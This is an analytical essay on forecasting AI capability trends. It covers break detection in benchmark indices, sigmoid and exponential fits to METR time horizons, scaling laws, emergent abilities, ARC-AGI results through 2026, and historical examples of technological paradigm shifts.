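| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
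| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For the time horizon, which is already a logarithm, a straight line means ordinary exponential growth and the exponential curve means something much faster.

The researchers used *expanding-window validation*. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, predicted the later scores and recorded the errors. They then added one observation at a time in date order, refitting every curve and predicting again, until no later scores remained. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. They also removed single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would perform best.

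The analysis used four versions of the data because release schedules can distort a trend. A company that splits one improvement into five small releases adds five points to the chart, which can look like faster progress. One version therefore used a value for every day, interpolated between records. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onward. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models worked best across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But several upward-bending curves also fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Curves that nearly agree over six months can give very different forecasts for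 three years ahead.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate cover mostly programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

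### How soon a break becomes visible

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also puts the break in April 2024. The rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just short of the doubling the paper required for detection. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

Tests on simulated histories, where the true rate of progress was known, measured how quickly the method detects a break. In a typical history, 600 models appeared over ten years, each was evaluated on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and progress suddenly sped up. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, whereas an eightfold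 acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one.

This speed came with frequent false alarms. In histories with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, and the method never misses a real acceleration, an alarm raises the probability to only about 40% at the average false-alarm rate. The paper therefore recommends using alarms as a reason to investigate further.

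Later data can confirm a break in a trend. Using scores available on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

The same data show how easily a pause can look like a slowdown. Claude Fable 5 had set the record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no newer model had beaten it by 1 September, although the trend line had risen to 165. Two months later, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The old trend implied about 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. The new score therefore raised the possibility of a second acceleration, but one score at the edge of an interval is weak evidence of that. Epoch AI has also moved the index to a new statistical method, described in *Updating the ECI methodology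 to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), so older and newer scores may not be exactly comparable.

### Could the scale produce the break?

We can measure how much the rate of progress has changed only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of progress, and no one has shown this for any measure of AI capability. In METR's data, which Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 has a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, GPT-5 137 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 289 minutes. In minutes, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, which took less than four months, was larger than all the progress from zero to GPT-5. But the same step was only 1.1 doublings, compared with 4.7 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Analysts prefer doublings because they make the trend a straight line, but a straight line doesn't show that each doubling is an equal gain in ability.

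The spacing of ECI points also depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as capability rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. The data hardly favour either shape, but the choice affects how far apart AI models are on the scale.

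This weakens the comparison between reasoning models and others, because the record-setting models in the two groups scored in almost separate ranges, 126 to 138 points for non-reasoning models and 137 to 162 for reasoning models. If the same improvement adds more points above 137 than below it, reasoning models will seem to improve faster even if they don't. The evidence for the initial jump is stronger. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, while GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model, reached only 137.6 two months later, and o1 would stay ahead under any rescaling that preserves the models' order.

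The ECI and METR's time horizon both show the 2024 break, as its defenders often point out, but the two measures could share a distortion. Both combine easy tasks, which distinguish early models from one another, with harder multi-step tasks, which distinguish later ones. Suppose a model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 98%. Its score then rises by 3 points on one-step tasks, but from 21% to 55% on 30-step tasks. Steady improvement can therefore look slow on the easy tasks and fast on the hard ones. The ECI tries to correct for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, and METR fits one slope per model across its whole suite, but neither correction is guaranteed to remove the effect.

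More than half of the benchmarks listed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* came out in or after April 2024, the month of the estimated break. This timing suggests that the apparent acceleration may come from the join between easy and hard tests. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with no such join, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI's own explanations for that result are just as plausible.

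Training aimed at particular benchmarks is another possible distortion, but the paper found little sign of it. Models scored 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress, on benchmarks that leading developers publicise than on others. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. However, the paper did not test whether the gap had grown.

Revenue has a natural unit, but growth in total revenue can still speed up just because faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Todd also notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue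 of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. A chart of the best model from any company can bend upward in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

### Slowdowns and the height of a plateau

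A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data fit such a curve about as well as an exponential. They fitted this formula to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon in minutes, d is the release date, σ is the standard sigmoid (S-shaped) function and γ is the upper limit. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. A sigmoid reaches half its limit at its inflection point, and METR estimated a horizon of 110 minutes for Grok 4, which was released a month later. The implied limit is therefore roughly 200 minutes.

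Later models passed that level quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the paper's data, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The sigmoid had fitted the data used to estimate it much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues calculated these errors in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons dominated the average. Giving GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of two adds a squared error of less than 0.1, while missing GPT-5's horizon by ten minutes adds 100. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a tenfold error counts equally for any model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, that they had no later data to test against and that continued exponential growth is plausible.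 They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

They also proposed a second model, in which the time horizon is a product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

This version of the model fits a separate sigmoid to each ability, with inflection points in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's time horizon would give about seven hours by that July. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was already above 16 hours in May 2026, higher than both forecasts. METR's task suite measures such long horizons poorly, so it is of little use for checking whether they have levelled off since. The ECI record of 174 in November does not suggest that they have.

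The failure of these forecasts doesn't rule out a plateau at a higher level. Early data cannot fix a sigmoid's upper limit, for a mathematical reason. With L for the limit, r for the early growth rate and t₀ for the date of the inflection point, the curve is:

h = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so h ≈ Le^(−rt₀) × e^(rt), which is an exponential. Early data are enough to estimate r and the product Le^(−rt₀), but not L and t₀ separately. If the early doubling time is seven months, doubling the limit and moving the inflection point seven months later gives practically the same early curve.

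A sigmoid's percentage shortfall from the exponential equals the percentage of its limit that it has already reached. It is 6% below the exponential at 6% of the limit, 20% below at 20%, and 50% below at the inflection point, which is halfway to the limit. METR's interval for GPT-5's time horizon runs from 67 to 271 minutes, a factor of about two in each direction. With that much uncertainty, a slowdown would be hard to see in any one model's horizon before the inflection point, although a run of several models would make it clearer.

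Epoch AI's study would not have settled whether progress is levelling off, because none of its eight curves levels off. The piecewise and reasoning-split curves can switch to a slower rate, but the study constrained the smooth curves so that they could only speed up. A fair test would include a sigmoid, which does level off, and also score it on later data.

### What a break says about its cause

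Reasoning models could have caused the break even though its estimated date, April 2024, is five months before the release of the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini. The estimate comes from fitting two joined lines, which cannot show a sudden jump in scores. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, the best-fitting join will tend to fall before September. When Epoch AI fits separate lines instead, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other in September 2024, and the two meet in early February if traced backwards.

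Some evidence also suggests that progress sped up before reasoning models. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the contrast may be exaggerated. On METR's time horizon, the break comes later, in October 2024, and the speed-up is smaller, at 40%.

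Even knowing exactly when the rate of progress changed would leave several possible causes. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers began to use more computing power when models answer, rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, and have models write out their reasoning.

The rate of progress can also rise without a new way of building AI, if AI systems help researchers apply existing methods faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this possibility from inside the company. Over 11 weeks, METR staff reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This speedup would be in addition to the 2024 acceleration, since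 nearly all of the baseline period came after it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate of the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Other reasonable methods gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

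Public scores are consistent with the main estimate. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's best ECI score rose by 14 points a year. It rose by another 24 points in the year to Claude Fable 5.2, though the change in Epoch AI's method may account for some of that rise.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR thought that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that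 much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy now depends on this kind of judgement. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's threshold has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI instead of from more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. The statistics alone cannot settle whether progress is twice as fast, since 2 is well inside the interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and they don't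 identify the cause of any acceleration.

A paradigm can also change without causing a break in the trend. Ge and colleagues proved that if several technologies multiply one another's effects and each levels off in turn, their combined effect can keep growing rapidly until the last one slows. A forecaster looking at the combined effect would see no break when one technology took over from another.

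A break test can show that an old extrapolation no longer holds in the domains the benchmarks cover, usually some months after the break. Finding the cause requires other evidence, such as records of computing power and staffing, or controlled training experiments. Detection may also become slower, because noise in the newest scores delays it the most, and Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

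## How to tell whether a new paradigm is needed

The best scores may rise more slowly because current methods are near their limit, because developers have spent less or released fewer models, or because scores have reached the benchmark's maximum. A forecaster therefore has to examine the methods as well as the trend to judge whether further progress needs a new paradigm. Economists and historians have tried to do this for older technologies, with mixed results.

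### S-curves and steps

In *Innovation* (1986), the management consultant Richard Foster popularised the *technology S-curve*, which plots a technology's performance against the effort spent on improving it. Early effort achieves little because engineers are still learning what works. Progress then speeds up until the technology nears a natural limit, where each gain takes more effort than the last. Foster advised companies to look for a replacement once the returns on effort began to fall.

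Charts of AI trends usually plot progress against time rather than effort, which can hide falling returns. Suppose every tenfold increase in spending adds ten points to a score, and spending grows tenfold every two years. The score rises by a steady five points a year, but each point costs ten times as much as it did two years earlier. A chart of the score against spending would already show it levelling off.

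A curve can also level off for one company and not for others. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Clayton Christensen studied disk drive makers, who disagreed about when the ferrite heads that read and wrote data had reached their limit. Some switched early to a newer type of head, while others kept improving ferrite heads for years.

Many technologies do not follow an S-curve. *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) tracked 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance mostly rose in steps, with sharp gains after long periods without any. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) extended the study to 25 technologies in six markets. A model of irregular steps and waits gave better predictions than eight alternatives, including exponential growth and several S-curves. Moore's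 law did not hold for every technology, even within a single market. Technologies with long average waits between steps continued to improve in large steps.

A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that a technology is exhausted. Sood and colleagues list several possible reasons why old technologies mature. A technology may have an innate limit, as Foster thought, it may become too large or complex, or engineers may run out of useful combinations of its parts. Companies may also abandon a technology because others are doing so, even though it could have improved further, as optical lithography did past its predicted limit.

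### Failures predicted by theory

The historian Edward Constant described another kind of evidence, the *presumptive anomaly*, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). It arises when a technology still works well, but scientific theory implies that the technology will fail under future conditions or that a very different system would do much better.

Constant's main example is the aircraft propeller. In the 1930s propeller aircraft were still getting faster, but a propeller loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound. The tips move forward with the aircraft as they rotate, so if they rotate at 250 metres a second and the aircraft flies at 100, their speed through the air is √(250² + 100²), or about 270 metres a second. If the aircraft flies at 200, their speed is about 320, which exceeds the speed of sound at high altitude (about 300). Theory also implied that a well-streamlined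 aircraft could fly much faster with another source of thrust. Engineers such as Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany therefore worked on jet engines while propellers were still improving.

The predicted limit held. The speed record for piston-engined aircraft rose 13% in 78 years, from 755 kilometres an hour in 1939 to 855 in 2017, while jets had passed 3,500 by 1976.

The engineers had a tested theory, a forecast of the conditions aircraft would meet, and a calculation connecting the two. AI forecasters rarely have all three, so they have to combine weaker kinds of evidence that a new paradigm is needed:

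- a proof that the present method cannot do the task
- a scaling curve that flattens before reaching the required level
- a need for more resources than anyone could realistically supply
- a failure that survives more data, better prompting and added tools
- a rival method that improves faster for the same effort

### Proofs that a method cannot do a task

The *transformer*, the neural-network design behind most current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each fragment of text, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve.

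In a simple example, someone repeatedly swaps pairs of cups in a row of five, and the model has to give the final order. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed size can answer immediately for every length of sequence, however much data it is trained on.

But transformers can solve many more problems, including this one, if they write out intermediate steps, as Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). The model can write down the order after each swap and continue from there. The original proof is still correct, but it applies to a transformer that answers immediately, not to the larger system people build around it.

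Such proofs can also mislead because they usually cover inputs of every length. A model that fails only on sequences of more than a million swaps would be good enough for almost any practical purpose. To count as evidence that a new paradigm is needed, a proof has to cover the system people would use, including its notes and tools, at the difficulty they care about.

### Flattening curves and the floor in the loss formula

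The best-known scaling curve for language models comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the *loss*, which measures the model's average error in predicting the next *token*, or fragment of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The researchers estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

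The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data would need about 100 times the computing power, and its loss would be 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81.

However large N and D become, the loss never falls below E, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor would make errors, since no reader can know for certain what name a novelist will give the next character. A loss curve that flattens near E may therefore mean that little predictable structure remains to learn from that text, rather than that the model has reached a limit on what it can do.

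Nobody measures E directly, and estimates of it vary. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from one of the original charts and estimated E at about 1.82. Their version gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, close to the original 1.94, but puts it only 0.16 above the floor, compared with 0.25 in the original. Two formulas can therefore give nearly the same figure for present performance while their estimates of the remaining improvement differ by more than a third.

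The loss is also an average over all tokens, while success on a task may depend on only a few. Leaving out the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a 2,000-token legal memo but hardly change its average loss. The floor applies only to one collection of text and doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning could add.

### Why smooth loss does not give smooth task scores

Scores on a task can stay near zero for years while the loss falls steadily. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3's scores on simple arithmetic problems were close to zero for the smaller versions and jumped at 13 billion parameters.

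Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the loss on each token is l, the chance of a correct answer is e^(−10l). The loss in this example falls in equal steps:

| Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
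|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 36.8% |

A benchmark of 100 questions would barely show the first two steps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its scores improved much more smoothly.

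Later work found that scoring rules do not explain every sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some benchmarks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring rules. Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from the loss, because they depend on how much probability the model gives the wrong options as well as the right one (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024).

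Before treating a score near zero as a ceiling, a forecaster can check whether the model is becoming more likely to produce the correct answer, or train a small model briefly on the task and see whether it improves. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that such training makes an ability appear in smaller models. In some cases, this let them predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If neither check shows improvement, the case for a ceiling is stronger.

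### Would the resources ever be available?

A capability can keep improving without levelling off and still improve too slowly to be useful. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05. Halving the loss would therefore take 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, that increase would take ten years, because 4^10 = 2^20.

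Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal:

| Exponent | Increase in computing power that halves the error | Time at fourfold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | About 1 trillion times | 20 years |
| 0.05 | About 1 million times | 10 years |
| 0.1 | About 1,000 times | 5 years |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 2.5 years |

The result also depends on whether "error" means the whole loss or only the part above the floor, the level below which loss cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor, so the whole loss can be halved. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has a floor of 1.69, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 can never fall by half. But halving the part above the floor takes only about 100 times as much computing power, or a little over three years of fourfold annual growth.

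The next step is to compare the requirement with what developers could afford. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today. A million times as much computing power would cost $1 quadrillion at today's prices, several times the world's annual economic output. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year for ten years, the cost would be about $30 trillion. If better algorithms also cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, the goal would take 5.6 years and cost about $310 billion. These rates are invented, but they show why a claim that the resources are out of reach has to account for expected improvements in price and efficiency.

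An AI method may need far more resources than the task itself requires. Erdil checks for this by comparing the method with the human brain. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which comes to about 10^24 over the roughly one billion seconds a person has lived by the age of 30. The largest AI training runs had passed that total by 2023. If an AI method would need a billion times more than that to learn something an ordinary adult can do, a much more efficient method must exist. The comparison does not show how to find it, and the estimate of the brain's operations could be wrong by a large factor. An inefficient method may also be good enough if developers can afford it.

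### Persistent failures and faster rivals

A failure that persists despite serious efforts to fix it is more likely to come from the method. Several developers should have trained on relevant data, since one company's difficulties may be its own, and testers should have improved the instructions and supplied suitable tools. If the success rate rises from 2% to 6% after these changes, that is evidence of slow progress, while a rate that stays at 2% is evidence of a barrier.

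This kind of evidence can mislead when nobody has invested much in the task, or when the test prevents the system from using an ability it has. It also covers only the additions people have tried so far.

Image recognition is a clear case of a rival, deep neural networks, overtaking an older method. In the ImageNet competition, programs had to identify the object in a photograph and were allowed five guesses. The best programs in 2010 and 2011 used features that people had largely designed by hand, and had error rates of 28% and 26%. In 2012 a deep neural network had an error rate of about 16%, while the best older method remained at 26%. By 2015 the best neural network's error rate was below 4%.

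Such comparisons are rarely so clear at the start. A new method often performs worse than the old one at first, and a few early results are not enough to estimate how fast it is improving. The old method may also keep improving, as optical lithography did. And a new technology may win because customers start to value a different quality. Sood and colleagues give the example of computer monitors, where makers of glass-tube screens competed on resolution and flat screens offered compactness.

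### ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a high score on a familiar task does not measure intelligence, because a developer can obtain skill at almost any single task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had.

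To measure this, Chollet created a set of puzzles later known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and most are easy for people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, later concluded that the set was imperfect because many of the puzzles could be solved by brute force, with a program that searches enormous numbers of possible rules.

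Scaling up language models hardly helped at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7% within the contest's spending limit, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing power. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large language model without o3's reasoning training, which scored only about 10%.

The flat curve was evidence about pretraining, not about reinforcement learning combined with longer reasoning. A forecast in mid-2024 that larger pretrained models alone would not solve ARC-AGI-1 would have been right, at least for the models that followed, but extending it to all language models would have made it wrong within months.

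ARC Prize then made harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 uses more complex puzzles of the same kind. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore simple games without instructions, work out the goal and plan its actions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | o3 | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% |
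| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models at launch | 0.26% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with retained reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with retained reasoning |

The rows for each test are not strictly comparable, because contest entries run offline on limited hardware and commercial models do not.

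The organisers' forecasts were partly right. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) judged that engineering was the main obstacle to higher accuracy on the first two tests, while better efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 a year later, so the accuracy forecast held up. The contest's hardware limits suggest that efficiency also improved a great deal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. The best system of December 2025 had scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle.

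Familiarity with the puzzles may explain some of the gains. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number, although the instructions did not mention ARC or colours. ARC Prize concluded that the training data probably contained many ARC puzzles. The hidden test puzzles were new, but they may have been similar enough to the public ones for that training to help.

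ARC-AGI-3 changed the benchmark's format, and ARC Prize expected it to require new ideas. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%. The failure soon appeared to persist across developers. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%.

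Part of the failure came from the test's setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With both settings enabled, it solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had solved more than the first under the official setup.

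GPT-6 Astra was a larger advance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it can carry forward only its own written notes. With OpenAI's settings it scored 99.9%, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". At maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they solved the games, but this proved wrong within six months.

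Rival methods have also made progress on these tests. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program with no neural networks that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Faisal reports that a small model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69%. These systems are very cheap, but one or two scores each are too few to show whether their curves are steeper than those of large language models.

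### Predicted limits that failed, and one that held

Predictions about what machines cannot do often assume that people will keep building them the same way. *The Future of Employment* (Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Erdil criticises the paper's premise that what computers can do depends on programmers' ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning overturned that premise, because a language model learns from examples how to answer a question, and its developers do not write the rules or fully understand them.

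Frey and Osborne did not rely entirely on this premise. They cited a 2004 forecast by the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who found it hard to imagine writing the rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic. By 2010 Google had announced its self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne therefore expected data to replace some hand-written rules, but they still treated creative and social intelligence as obstacles to automation. They were also right that computers do best where success is easy to evaluate, although one reason today is that reinforcement learning needs a reward.

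Erdil's second example is the view of AI systems as "prediction machines", which was popular among economists in the late 2010s. Most successful systems at that time learned from labelled examples to predict things such as whether a photograph contained a cat. Economists projected cheaper and better predictions, and largely failed to foresee systems that generate text, images and programs. Erdil concludes that extending a trend works best for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and works badly for tasks that present systems cannot do at all, because a change of method can make those possible.

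In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the limits of simple neural networks and predicted failures that no later work has reversed. The simplest case is a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The unit switches on if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ, where w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one input is 1. That requires:

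1. With both inputs at 0 the unit stays off, so θ is at least 0.
2. With only one input at 1 it switches on, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ.
3. With both inputs at 1 it stays off, so w₁ + w₂ is at most θ.

The second requirement makes w₁ + w₂ greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, which contradicts the third requirement. No amount of data or computing power could therefore train this unit to do the task.

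A network with one more layer of units can do it easily. In the 1980s researchers popularised a practical way to train such networks, and current language models descend from them. So the limit that Minsky and Papert proved applied to single-layer networks, but not to neural networks in general.

### When does an addition make a new paradigm?

Whether o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 required a new paradigm depends on how broadly "paradigm" is defined. Under the broader definition that Jensen and colleagues use, the existing paradigm sufficed, because a language model solved the puzzles once OpenAI had trained it to reason for longer. ARC Prize holds that language models failed until a new paradigm arrived, and it ranks the invention of reasoning systems alongside that of language models. Both sides accept the same scores, so scores cannot settle the disagreement.

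GPT-6 Astra's result is even more open to interpretation. To play the games, the model wrote compact notes on the objects, rules and planned moves, somewhat like algebra. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, considered this a vindication of *neurosymbolic AI*, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Jensen and colleagues had listed neurosymbolic AI among six possible successors to the current paradigm. But writing useful notes to itself can also be seen as something an ordinary language model does. Marcus adds that outsiders know too little about how the system works to tell how much of the advance came from a new design.

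Often no single addition is responsible for a system's results. Frieder's contest entries combined an existing language model, compressed to fit the hardware, with several other parts. For ARC-AGI-2, independent agents wrote and tested solutions, and a separate "refiner" inspected and revised them. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent recorded the rules it had confirmed in files. One of the chosen submissions for each test also used reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the results to the combination of many such choices, so no single one marks the arrival of a new paradigm.

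One possible criterion comes from the economist Brian Arthur, who in *The structure of invention* treats a technology as radically new if it achieves its purpose through a different basic principle. But whether the principle counts as different depends on the level of description. A jet engine replaced pistons with a turbine, which was a new principle for an engine, yet both jets and propellers drive an aircraft forward by pushing air backwards. Similarly, a reasoning model still produces one token at a time, as earlier language models did, but it learned how to reason from rewards as well as from predicting text.

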